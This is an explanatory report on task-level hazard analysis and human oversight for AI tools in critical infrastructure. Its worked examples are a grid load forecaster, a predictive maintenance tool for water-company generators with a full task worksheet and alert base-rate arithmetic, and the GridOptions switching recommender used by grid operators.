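# Task-level hazard analysis and human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure

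## From an AI use case to the tasks it changes

Task-level hazard analysis identifies how an AI system could cause harm by examining the tasks it changes. Engineers have long studied the hazards of machines and the errors of the people who run them. Task-level analysis extends this work to AI in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, transport, communications and emergency services whose failure would seriously harm a society. It starts from the observation that a model's danger depends on what people do with its output and how long they have to notice a mistake.

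Suppose a regional electricity company uses one model to forecast the load on each of its lines. A maintenance planner uses the forecasts to choose a week next month when one line can go out of service while a neighbouring line carries the load of both. A control room operator uses them to decide whether to switch an extra district onto a line tonight. In each case, the line taking the extra load can safely carry 50 megawatts, the model forecasts a peak of 42, and the true peak will be 55.

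The software and the 13-megawatt error are the same in both tasks, but the planner has weeks to correct the error and the operator has perhaps an hour. Newer forecasts arrive every day, and when one shows the higher figure, the planner moves the job and rebooks a crew. For the operator, the load climbs past the limit after the switch, and somebody has to notice and move the district back before the line overheats or a protective relay disconnects it.

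Errors in the maintenance use have mild consequences only because someone checks again before the line goes out of service. If the company drops that check because the forecasts have been good for a year, the operator has to deal with the planner's error on the morning of the job. Inspecting the model alone would never reveal this risk.

### The basic terms

US law defines critical infrastructure as the systems and assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors, from dams to financial services. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, lists all 16 sectors. Much of this infrastructure runs on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational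 Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems among its examples.

A *use case* is a statement of what an AI system is for, who uses it, what it receives and what it produces. For example, a system might use live substation readings to forecast tonight's peak on each line, to help the evening operator decide on switching. "Load forecasting" alone is too vague because it doesn't specify the user, the inputs or the purpose. A *task* is a piece of work with a goal, a trigger, a time limit and a person or system that performs it. In this example, the operator's task is to decide on switching. The goal is to keep every line within its limit, the trigger is a line that looks likely to exceed its limit, and the operator must finish before the evening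 peak. This is a *critical task* because doing it wrongly, late or not at all can cause serious harm or fail to prevent it.

A *hazard* is a state of the system, such as a power line carrying more than its limit, that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. An overload on a cold, windy night is the same hazard, but the risk is lower because the weather cools the line.

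*Safety* here means physical safety, as it does in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Nine agencies from seven countries issued this guidance, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart. The guidance uses *security* for the protection of information and information systems. When an intruder falsifies a reading, the security breach is also a safety problem, and a hazard analyst treats it as one more way for a task to go wrong.

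### The chain of steps

The analysis runs from the use case to a set of tests. In short, with the switching decision as the example:

1. State the use case and the AI's authority. Write down whether the forecast only informs the operator, whether the software may propose a switching plan, and whether it may ever carry one out.
2. List the tasks around it in normal, abnormal and emergency operation. The night when a storm silences two substations belongs on the list as much as an ordinary Tuesday.
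3. Mark every task whose information, decision, action or timing the AI changes. Include the tasks it creates, such as comparing the forecast with live readings, and the tasks that disappear, such as the estimate operators used to work out by hand. This is *task mapping*.
4. Pick out the critical tasks.
5. Ask how each of them can fail. Someone may do it wrongly, too late or not at all. Ask too what a bad forecast would look like on the screen, because it will usually look like a good one.
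6. Assign oversight. Decide which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to people, to machines or to both (*function allocation*), who can stop the AI, and what happens to the system if it fails.
7. Write *safety requirements*: testable conditions that the AI, the people or the surrounding equipment must meet to keep a hazard in check.
8. Repeat the analysis when the model or its use changes. Retraining is an obvious occasion. A less obvious one is the day the planner's forecast starts to appear on a control room screen because someone found it handy.

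Oversight in step 6 takes two common forms. With a *human in the loop*, the AI's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Neither is much use without a *failsafe*, a mechanism that brings the system to a safe state, or back to simpler control, when something fails. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit letting AI actively control OT without a human in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control.

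Vague assurances tend to fail at step 7. "The operator shall supervise the forecast" is worthless as a requirement because no trial could show that anyone had broken it. An engineer could check this one in an afternoon: "If a substation reading is more than five minutes old, the display removes the forecast for that line and sounds an alert." Requirements on people must be testable too. For example, the company could give operators in a simulator a forecast that is 13 megawatts too low and count how many reverse the switch in time. The pass mark should be based on how long the line can withstand the overload.

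Most of these steps are old. Human factors specialists have long listed tasks and identified the critical ones, and safety engineers have long worked out how each part of a system can fail and set requirements based on the results. Chemical plants repeat their hazard reviews after a change. Some of the other steps come from AI governance. The framework for bank examiners in OCC (2026), from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, first covers defined purpose and permitted use, then criticality ratings, then controls with humans in and on the loop.

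Step 3, which links a use case to the tasks it affects, is the least developed. In a fictional example, CISA and its partners assess an AI maintenance tool for an industrial generator. They ask for reliable failure detection, but the only risk they list is that staff might replace equipment too early. Listing the tasks would have revealed the opposite risk, that the tool misses a failure, as the completed worksheet for that generator shows. Placing step 3 in the middle and following the same task through to a test is this report's own synthesis, and it has less authority behind it than the parts it connects.

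### Which part of the work the AI takes over

To mark the tasks in step 3, an analyst needs words for the ways an AI can change them. These usually come from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They were cautious because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An older ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank placed a whole system at a single point between manual and automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

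In the control room, software *gathers information* when it collects the substation readings and discards those that seem faulty. It *analyses* when it uses the readings to forecast tonight's peak. It *decides* when it picks a switching plan, and it *acts* when it opens and closes the switches. The electricity company's tool is highly automated in gathering and analysis, and leaves deciding and acting to the operator.

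The planner's tool and the operator's tool have identical profiles when described this way. The stages show where a task has changed but not how much the change matters, so the analyst still needs to know the time limit and the consequences.

The stages are most useful for showing where human approval gives little protection. If the software discards a true reading as faulty, for example, the operator sees no sign that the decisive number is missing and approves a switching plan that looks sensible. The human was in the loop at the deciding stage, but the error happened at the gathering stage. The same reasoning suggests a limit to the rule in CISA's guidance that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A language model that only summarises the log at shift handover makes no safety decision, but it affects what the next operator knows when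 making one, so an omission in the summary could matter as much as a bad recommendation.

Designers who follow the four-stage model first judge a proposed level of automation by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill decay. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. One danger is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. This report discusses the evidence for it in connection with emergency calls. Another danger is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise automation and must suddenly take over.

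CISA and its partners warn of both. They suggest training OT staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do when the two disagree. Each such check is a new task from step 3, and staff may not have time to do it during the evening peak.

Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, agree with a colleague, Kaber, that models built on human information processing, such as the four stages, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial settings toward the problems that designers of real operating environments face. This is a serious objection to using a stage-and-level profile to predict human performance. It matters much less here, where the four stages are a checklist for finding out what has changed. It would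 take a trial with operators to find out whether they catch a bad forecast.

### Where the AI sits in the network

Engineers often describe an AI tool by its place in the plant's network. They usually use the Purdue Model, which sorts an industrial site's devices and networks into levels, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business systems at the top. CISA and its partners give an example of AI at every level.

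| Level | What sits there | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators that touch the physical process | Device data used to train models or to spot large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
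| 2: local supervision | Control and data acquisition systems, operator screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store past process data | Maintenance prediction and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | IT systems for business processes and decisions | Language models and agents that improve workflows; threat detection across OT and IT data |

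Predictive models are typical of Levels 0 to 3. Language models usually run at Levels 4 and 5, often using data exported from the plant.

The levels in the table help identify timing and security concerns, but AI used in the office is not necessarily safer than AI at a lower level. A model that takes part in a control loop at Level 1 has to meet strict timing limits, and a connection from the business network down into the plant gives an intruder a path. CISA and its partners therefore encourage designs that push data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network.

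Such a design closes the network path, but the advice can still affect the equipment through the operator. The company's forecasting model may run on an office server at Level 4 with no connection to any switch. If its forecast is wrong, an operator who relies on it may still move a district onto the wrong line.

Cyber defence also shows why the analyst has to judge criticality from the list of tasks rather than the network level. The agencies put autonomous defence of OT and IT systems at Levels 4 and 5, but a defensive agent that isolates a suspicious part of the network might also cut off the control room's readings during an attack, when operators need them most. A Level 1 model that flags odd vibrations for a weekly review may change no critical task. The network level is still good evidence about timing and exposure to attack.

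### How far official risk assessments have got

Less is publicly known about AI in infrastructure than the volume of guidance suggests. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US federal reports on finance, energy and water before a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They often could not tell whether a reported use involved generative AI or an older kind of model, or whether it had been put into service. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). They also concluded that it was unknown how many organisations in these sectors use AI, what they use it for, and how the risks differ between uses. Their review is two years old and surely understates present use, but a task analysis would address the last of these unknowns, how the risks differ between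 uses.

The sector assessments show the same gap more precisely. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the federal agencies responsible for each sector 90 days to assess the risks of AI in that sector. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO checked the assessments against six activities drawn from federal policy and guidance and published the results in December 2024.

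| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks (threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood, impact) | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify mitigation strategies | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match mitigation strategies to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

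Every agency listed uses of AI and nearly all listed remedies, but they mostly left out the reasoning that should connect the two. Only one assessment gave the likelihood of anything going wrong. Without likelihoods, agencies could not work out the level of risk or decide which remedies to fund first. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

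The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the speed at which AI was changing. GAO also faulted the template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, because it left out likelihood, the level of risk and which remedies addressed which risks. A better template will not fix another problem CISA officials cited, the scarcity of historical data on AI in these sectors.

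Part of the trouble is probably that use cases are too broad. Nobody can put a sensible probability on "AI for monitoring infrastructure". An electricity company could at least attempt one for "the forecast is more than 10 megawatts too low on a night when the line is near its limit", because it has its own records of past forecasts and loads. A simulator can help estimate how often the operator would then accept the forecast. Task mapping divides a question nobody can answer into several smaller ones, some of which can be answered, although it creates no data about rare disasters. The companies hold the records, so a federal agency that writes about a whole sector could not do this work alone.

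Progress since then has been slow. DHS had already issued a revised template in August 2024, which asks agencies to match remedies to use cases and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that the template still did not fully cover the likelihood and level of risk. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close this gap and expected to issue further guidance by 31 March 2025. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required the yearly assessments. DHS also paused National Security Memorandum 22, the wider federal policy on infrastructure security, for a review under another order issued that March. GAO lists its recommendation as open. As of February 2026, DHS expected to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years later than first planned.

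CISA prepared the templates. According to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts in October and had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities. An infrastructure company that waits for a complete federal method will probably wait a long time.

### NIST's planned profile

The most relevant federal work in progress is a NIST profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026. The profile will adapt NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* to the needs of infrastructure operators. The framework is a voluntary guide from January 2023 that NIST is now revising. The profile should point operators to specific risk management practices and help them tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system.

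Sheh and Stanley want the profile to cover requirements that office software seldom has to meet, such as deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) and fail-safe operation. They also want it to reconcile the vocabularies of AI and infrastructure engineering, and to allow for old equipment spread over long distances. On the page for its *Concept Note*, NIST invites people from every sector to join a mailing list and a planned Slack channel and to comment as the work proceeds.

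NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the concept note under the framework. Under an executive order of 29 September, NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence" in its communications, so a draft may appear under that name.

Most of the note's examples pair a kind of AI with a property that would make it more trustworthy. A plant monitoring system, for instance, is hardened against hostile input, and staff or software watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. Another is an optimiser that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts human supervisors to take additional measures. A developer can build and test that property, but the alert also starts a task for the supervisors. Somebody has to decide what the additional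 measures are and how many minutes the supervisors will have to take them, and then find out whether the supervisors can still run the process without the optimiser.

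## Predictive maintenance of a generator: a full task and hazard analysis

A predictive maintenance tool estimates when a machine will fail so that people can repair it first. In the fictional assessment by CISA and its partners, an organisation considers such a tool for an industrial generator because breakdowns are expensive and reduce running time. It wants to detect potential failures 30 days in advance, with "rare" erroneous alarms and enough context for staff to act on the alarms they receive. It will consider the project successful if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a machine runs, improves by 10%.

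On paper, the project looks safe. The only listed risk is early replacement of equipment, and because the tool only advises, it stays well within the limits that CISA and its partners set on AI in control and safety decisions.

In this example, a water company adopts the tool for 500 generators that power its pumping stations. Each station has a standby unit that can run the pumps for eight hours, after which homes start to lose water. Before the company adopted the tool, a technician visited every generator once a month, listened to it, measured its vibration and took an oil sample. Now technicians visit a generator when the tool issues an alert for it.

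This change creates three more risks across the tasks. The tool can miss a failure, so a generator stops without warning. The company can drop the monthly visits because the tool has raised no alert, which removes the check that would have caught the missed failure. And technicians who no longer examine healthy generators gradually forget how one sounds, so they are worse at diagnosing faults when the tool breaks down.

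These risks make each other worse, and the success measures would not show them at first. Cancelling 500 visits a month cuts maintenance costs immediately, but the first missed failure may not happen for a year or more. CISA and its partners did not apply their general warnings about over-reliance and lost skill to the generator. A worksheet organised by task makes such an omission much harder.

### Safety critical task analysis

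The method for filling in such a worksheet comes from the oil, gas and chemical industries. Its fullest public description is *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), published by the Energy Institute, a London-based professional body for the energy industry. The first six of the method's eight steps produce the analysis. In the last two, the company puts the safety measures in place and checks whether they and the process work.

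Analysts begin with the main hazards of the site. The Energy Institute counts fires, explosions and toxic releases as main hazards, and leaves everyday injuries such as a trapped finger to other assessments. It takes its definition of a major accident from British rules on dangerous substances, which would not cover a town losing its water. An infrastructure company therefore has to add the loss of its service as a main hazard. This is a small extension of the method, since some companies already apply it to critical production tasks. The water company's two main hazards would be pumps without power for more than eight hours and a fuel or oil fire at a generator.

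The second step is to select the critical tasks. Analysts collect candidates from procedures, maintenance schedules, earlier hazard studies and incident reports, and from walks around the plant with the people who run it. They rank the tasks by how bad a human failure would be and how much each task depends on people. One company with 60 process units cut its list from 14,000 tasks to 1,400 this way, while a site that stores and distributes liquefied gas ended up with 12.

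Practitioners told the Energy Institute that maintenance, inspection and testing are often left out at this stage, because many such tasks have no written procedure or belong to contractors. Nearly every task around the generator falls into these categories. AI may also lead analysts to leave out manual diagnosis. Once the tool does most of the diagnosis, the manual task scores low for human involvement, although the company depends on it whenever the tool fails. The guidance allows analysts to keep a low-scoring task if they record why, and they should keep this one.

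Next, analysts use documents, interviews and observation to learn how people do each task, then break it into steps, usually through hierarchical task analysis. NOPSEMA's *Critical task analysis* (2026), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, demonstrates this technique on the six-monthly inspection of a crane. It divides the overall goal into smaller goals, such as inspecting the engine, and then into single operations, such as setting a torque wrench. A *plan* gives the order of the steps and any branches. For the generator, the inspection steps might be to read the alert, measure vibration with a hand-held meter, take an oil sample, compare both with earlier results, and record a finding. The plan would also have the technician measure again and call an engineer if the meter reading conflicts with the tool's output.

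The fifth step is to ask how each operation can go wrong. A team that knows the job works through a list of guidewords, such as "check omitted", "right check on wrong object" and "operation too early/late". For the inspection, the failures they find include measuring the wrong bearing, comparing the oil with a neighbouring generator's results, and sending the sample to a laboratory that replies after the generator has failed. For each failure, the team notes who could catch it in time and what happens if nobody does. Trying every guideword on every step would take too long, so the session leader usually picks a subset.

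The team also records *performance influencing factors*, the conditions that make an error likely, such as poor lighting, unclear labels, fatigue, interruptions and pressure to finish. A technician with six alerts to clear before the weekend is more likely to skip the oil sample than one with a single alert.

The sixth step is to consider controls in order of priority. The team first asks whether the company can remove the hazard, then whether it can take the human contribution out of the task, for instance with more reliable automation. Next, it considers extra barriers against the consequences, and devices such as interlocks that physically prevent a wrong action. It considers better lighting, procedures and training last. Training in particular does little about slips and lapses, because a technician who knows how to tighten a bolt can still forget one.

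The Energy Institute adds that a new control can bring new failures and needs its own analysis. The prediction tool is itself a control, since the company bought it to catch faults that people miss.

### Human and AI duties side by side

An ordinary task analysis lists what people do. In Dominic Furniss's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultancy Human Reliability proposes extending this method to AI. The analyst keeps the hierarchy of steps but marks whether a person or the AI does each one, and shows where information passes between the two.

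Furniss's example starts with three steps: an operator checks a reading, the operator adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With AI there are seven. The AI monitors the reading and alerts the operator to a deviation. The operator reviews the AI's recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The AI then makes the adjustment, the operator monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the AI's log and approves the change. People now perform four steps instead of three. The operator now judges the AI's output instead of taking readings and turning valves, which requires different training and a different screen.

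The analyst then looks for failures in the AI itself, in how people work with it, and in the design. The second group includes automation bias, the out-of-the-loop problem, and confusion about what the AI is doing. Human Reliability also adds to the list of performance influencing factors. These additions include how often the system needs a person to act, since people respond poorly to events that almost never happen, and whether a partial failure of the AI is obvious to the people around it.

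A map of the generator tool drawn this way has no step for when the tool raises no alert. The maintenance planner handles the alerts, but nobody checks the other generators, even though "no alert" is also an output and is sometimes wrong. The analyst can fill this gap by adding a routine inspection that goes ahead whether or not the tool raises an alert.

### The worksheet

The worksheet below covers five critical tasks at the imagined water company. The numbers in the last column are illustrative. A real company would derive them from its own equipment, for example from how long its standby units last.

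| Task | How it can fail | Consequence | Oversight | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the alert | The planner dismisses a true alert after many false ones. Sensor data stop and the screen still shows "healthy". | The generator fails without warning and the pumps have eight hours of standby power. | The planner answers every alert. A supervisor sees any that stay open for two working days. | Each alert names the part and the readings behind it. If data stop for an hour, the screen shows "no data". |
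| Inspect | The technician looks only where the alert points. The company drops visits to generators without alerts. | A fault the tool cannot detect keeps growing. | The technician's finding can overrule the tool. Only the chief engineer can cancel routine visits. | Every generator gets a full inspection every three months. Technicians find nine of ten planted faults in a yearly test. |
| Defer or schedule an outage | The planner postpones the repair repeatedly, or replaces a sound part. | The generator fails while it waits, or stands idle for nothing. | An engineer outside the planning team approves each deferral. | No alert closes without a repair or a signed reason. Each deferral has an end date and an interim check that can detect the same fault. |
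| Return to service | The technician leaves a bolt loose or a protective trip switched off. The tool still compares new parts with old readings. | The repaired generator fails or runs unprotected. Later alerts are unreliable. | A second technician checks the trips. An engineer confirms the tool's new baseline. | The generator carries full load for two hours with every trip working before the standby unit stands down. |
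| Run without the tool | Nobody notices that the tool is down, or staff cannot diagnose a fault from raw readings. | Faults go unseen for weeks. | The shift supervisor declares the tool out of use and starts manual rounds. | Manual rounds begin within 24 hours. Each team works one week a year without the tool and meets the same pass mark for planted faults. |

The fourth row shows that early replacement, the risk in the original assessment, is also a safety risk. A false alarm can lead a mechanic to open up a working machine and, by making a mistake in the repair, cause the failure that was wrongly predicted. In its crane example, NOPSEMA lists the mistakes a mechanic can make when changing an engine mount, including putting the worn one back and setting the torque wrench wrongly.

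The third row also has a time limit that the 30-day goal leaves out. If a replacement bearing takes six weeks to arrive, 30 days' warning is too short unless the company keeps a spare.

A transformer fire at a London substation shows how the third row can go wrong, although it involved neither a generator nor AI. The fire, at North Hyde on 20 March 2025, cut power to more than 71,000 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), moisture had most likely entered a bushing, an insulated connector that carries high voltage into the transformer. An oil sample had shown high moisture in July 2018. Under the guidance of the owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, such a reading meant an imminent fault, and staff should have replaced the bushing. The reading was recorded in the company's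 system, but nobody acted on it.

The owner then postponed basic maintenance on the transformer four times. The first three postponements were due to higher-risk work in 2021, a problem with a neighbouring transformer in 2022, and a defect at another substation in 2024. The owner then moved the outage planned for May 2025 to November to make better use of staff and equipment. Oil sampling was not part of basic maintenance, but NESO considers that staff could have taken a new sample during an outage.

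The owner checked the transformer every three months for radio interference and excess heat. These surveys could not detect moisture in the bushing, though they might have detected its effects. The last one, in December 2024, raised no concerns. The transformer's overall health score was also good, at 12.7 on a scale where 100 means the end of its life, but the score left out bushings because they are replaceable. An AI tool that reports one health score per generator could hide a bad component in the same way.

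The regulator, Ofgem (2025), described the fault as preventable and opened an enforcement investigation. The warning had come more than six years before the fire, so a better prediction would have added little. The company needed a rule that required a response to the reading, and an interim check that could detect moisture. The third row includes both requirements.

### How many alerts are real

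The first row depends on how often an alert is correct, which is usually less often than people expect. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the water company's 500 generators will fail within 30 days. The tool detects 90% of coming failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy generators.

The tool catches 9 of the 10 failures. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 490 healthy generators, which adds about 25 false alarms. The planner therefore receives about 34 alerts, of which 9 are real, or about one in four. The tool is wrong about only a small share of healthy generators, but they outnumber the failing ones 49 to 1.

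The result changes a great deal with the false alarm rate and with how rare failures are:

| Generators about to fail | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 500 | 5% | 9 | 24.5 | 27% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 9 | 9.8 | 48% |
| 10 of 500 | 1% | 9 | 4.9 | 65% |
| 1 of 500 | 5% | 0.9 | 25 | 3% |

The last line probably comes closest to a well-kept fleet, and there the planner would see almost 30 alerts for each real one.

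In the original example, three out of four inspections find nothing. If each takes four hours, the 34 alerts fill most of one technician's month, and about 100 of the 136 hours go to healthy machines. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators and add to their mental load. Technicians will also come to expect nothing and look less carefully. They would still be wrong to ignore the alerts, because a generator with an alert has about a 1 in 4 chance of failing within the month, compared with 1 in 50 for a generator picked at random. Training should give technicians both figures, so that they don't conclude from a run of false alarms that the tool is broken.

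The absence of an alert lowers the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 470. If the pattern repeats, that still leaves one unexpected failure a month across the fleet, or 12 a year, so the worksheet keeps the routine inspections.

The calculation also shows that requiring erroneous alarms to be rare is too weak. A supplier could truthfully call a 5% false alarm rate rare, even though most of the alerts the planner receives would be false. A better requirement would state the share of alerts that must be real. For at least half to be real, with 90% detection, the company needs a false alarm rate of about 1.8% or less.

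That figure isn't enough by itself either, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, which makes the tool miss more failures. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms from 25 to 5 but catches only 7 failures. The technicians save 22 inspections a month, and two more pumping stations lose their generators without warning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an inspection costs and how reliable the standby units are, so the company, not the supplier, should decide. The requirement might read: "On the company's own records, the tool detects at least 90% of failures 30 days ahead, and at least half of its alerts precede a real fault."

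Measuring the tool's detection rate precisely takes data on many failures. If the tool catches 9 failures out of 10 in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. A company with few failures may have to pool its records with those of other companies that run the same model of generator.

Once the tool is in use, the evidence gets harder to interpret, because nobody can tell whether a repaired generator would have failed. Technicians should therefore examine each part they remove and record its condition. This is another new task, and a busy team will be tempted to skip it.

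### Slow analysis and work as written

The most common complaint about the method is that it takes too long. *The human factor*, by the consultancy Risktec, gives this belief as one reason companies have analysed their critical tasks less than their hardware. The complaint is partly justified. The Energy Institute estimates that an experienced, prepared team needs half a day to analyse a simple task, and that a complicated task or a first attempt takes a few days. At half a day each, the 1,400 tasks of the company with 60 process units would take 700 working days.

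Practitioners reply that nobody needs to analyse every task from scratch. One refinery chose 44 representative tasks, studied only their critical steps and reused the findings across similar units, while checking for local differences such as poor access or lighting. The water company could analyse its five tasks at one pumping station in half a week to three weeks, then check the other stations for differences. Human Reliability recommends starting during design and refining the analysis as the design changes. For an AI tool, this means starting before the company signs a contract that fixes what an alert contains.

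This reply is weaker for AI in one respect. The Energy Institute expects an analysis to stay valid until the plant, product, procedure or workforce changes, which can take years at an established site, but a supplier may update an AI model every few months. The company could keep the cost down by testing each new version on a fixed set of past failures and reopening the worksheet only if the detection rate, the number of alerts or the kinds of fault detected have changed.

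A deeper objection is that the analysis may not describe the work people actually do. Ashraf (2026), in *Performance Analysis Technique*, draws on safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's distinction between *work-as-imagined*, the ideal sequence of steps in a procedure, and *work-as-done*, what frontline workers really do. Managers have typically treated any difference between the two as a violation. Ashraf argues for studying the trade-offs people make in normal operations as well as in emergencies.

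Practitioners accept that the written procedure can differ from the actual work, and say that a good analysis is how a company finds the differences. In Human Reliability's *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)*, the analyst drafts the steps from the written procedure, then corrects the draft in a workshop with frontline staff and on a walk through the task. The draft almost always changes. On the walk, staff sometimes struggle to find a valve that they said in the workshop they used often. Human Reliability has also seen a few sites copy the procedure into a spreadsheet and analyse that, which is what critics fear.

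The Energy Institute describes a case in which watching the work revealed a problem at a chemical site. Operators had to connect a nitrogen hose to each drum of organic peroxide before emptying it, to prevent an explosion. The team reviewed the written procedure, then watched the task. They saw that plastic and metal drums needed different adaptors, and that the mix confused operators and distracted them from the critical steps. Their recommendations included hanging the adaptors on a board beside the job.

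These replies make a convincing case for what a careful analysis can do, but they are weaker evidence of what analyses typically do. The consultancies sell the analysis, the training or the software, and the Energy Institute supports its claim of better safety with users' reports. The method also depends on people being willing to talk. Furniss recalls a study of intensive care in which nurses sometimes gave urgent medicine without a prescription because no doctor was available. The researchers considered a system that would let nurses record the dose and alert a doctor at once, but the nurses didn't want managers to find out about the practice and stop it. An AI system built on the official rules might have blocked the medicine.

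Technicians probably have informal practices of this kind for the generators too. A technician who comes to fix a pump may stop to listen to the generator next to it, though no procedure mentions this. If the company cancels the monthly visits, it also loses this check, without anyone deciding to remove it. The technicians may not think to mention the habit in a meeting, so the analyst should walk the round with several of them before the company cancels any visits.

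## AI advice in the power grid control room

A control room operator who follows bad advice about the power grid may have only minutes to undo it, while the water company has weeks to discover that its maintenance tool missed a failing generator. Undoing the action also means switching live equipment a second time. Few operators get such advice from AI yet. GridOptions, one of the first tools to give it, advises operators at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, on ways to relieve overloaded lines.

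### How operators relieve an overloaded line

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and eventually protective equipment disconnects it. Its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. A large blackout can start this way, so operators try to prevent overloads, or *congestion*.

Operators also guard against overloads that no meter shows yet. Suppose three identical lines share a load of 120 megawatts and each can carry 50. Each carries 40, and no alarm sounds. If a fault disconnects one line, the other two must carry 60 each. Operators follow a rule called *N−1*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element. The three lines already count as congested under this rule.

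Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe how grid operators work today, drawing on a workshop with grid, rail and air traffic companies. The job of relieving a line breaks down into six tasks:

1. *Detect.* The operator compares measurements and forecasts with the limits of each line.
2. *Simulate.* A computer model of the grid shows what will happen if nobody acts, and what will happen if a line fails.
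3. *Choose a remedy.* The operator can connect the grid differently, change what power stations produce, limit consumption or use batteries. Operators find candidates mostly from experience and try each one in the simulation.
4. *Coordinate.* Field crews, other control centres and neighbouring grid companies may all have a part in the plan. Rules set in advance who leads.
5. *Switch.* At TenneT, operators give directions for a switching action by telephone.
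6. *Verify.* The operator checks whether the new readings match the simulation.

The *last time to decide* on a remedy is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 18:50, and coordinating and switching take 12 minutes, the operator has to start by 18:38. An alarm at 18:30 would leave eight minutes to simulate remedies and choose one. According to *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), however, operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance.

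### Where the recommender comes in

Changing how the grid is connected is cheap because nobody has to pay a power station to change its output, but operators do it less than they could. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) attribute this to how quickly the number of possible actions grows. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed allow about a million arrangements and thirty allow about a billion, but an operator can try perhaps a handful in an evening.

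GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead, searches for possible plans and offers operators several that differ in how well they keep the grid within its limits and how complicated they are to carry out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators see evidence for and against each plan, whereas a simpler tool would give them one recommendation to accept or reject. This design should make operators less likely to trust the tool too much or too little.

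The tool therefore takes over much of the simulation and most of the search for a remedy. It also adds the task of comparing the plans. People still do the coordinating, switching and verifying.

Other AI tools in the same room affect different tasks, some of them less obviously:

| Tool | Critical tasks it touches | What a bad output could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Detect | A peak that is too low, so nobody looks for a remedy |
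| Reader of outage notices | Simulate; switch | A line marked as in service on a day when a crew is working on it |
| Report drafter | Detect and verify, on the next shift | A handover note that leaves out a temporary connection |
| Switching recommender | Simulate; choose a remedy; through these, coordinate and switch | A good plan for a grid that differs from the real one |

Errors from the forecaster and the notice reader can also lead to bad recommendations if the recommender takes its data from them. An analyst who studies only the recommender would probably assume those data are correct.

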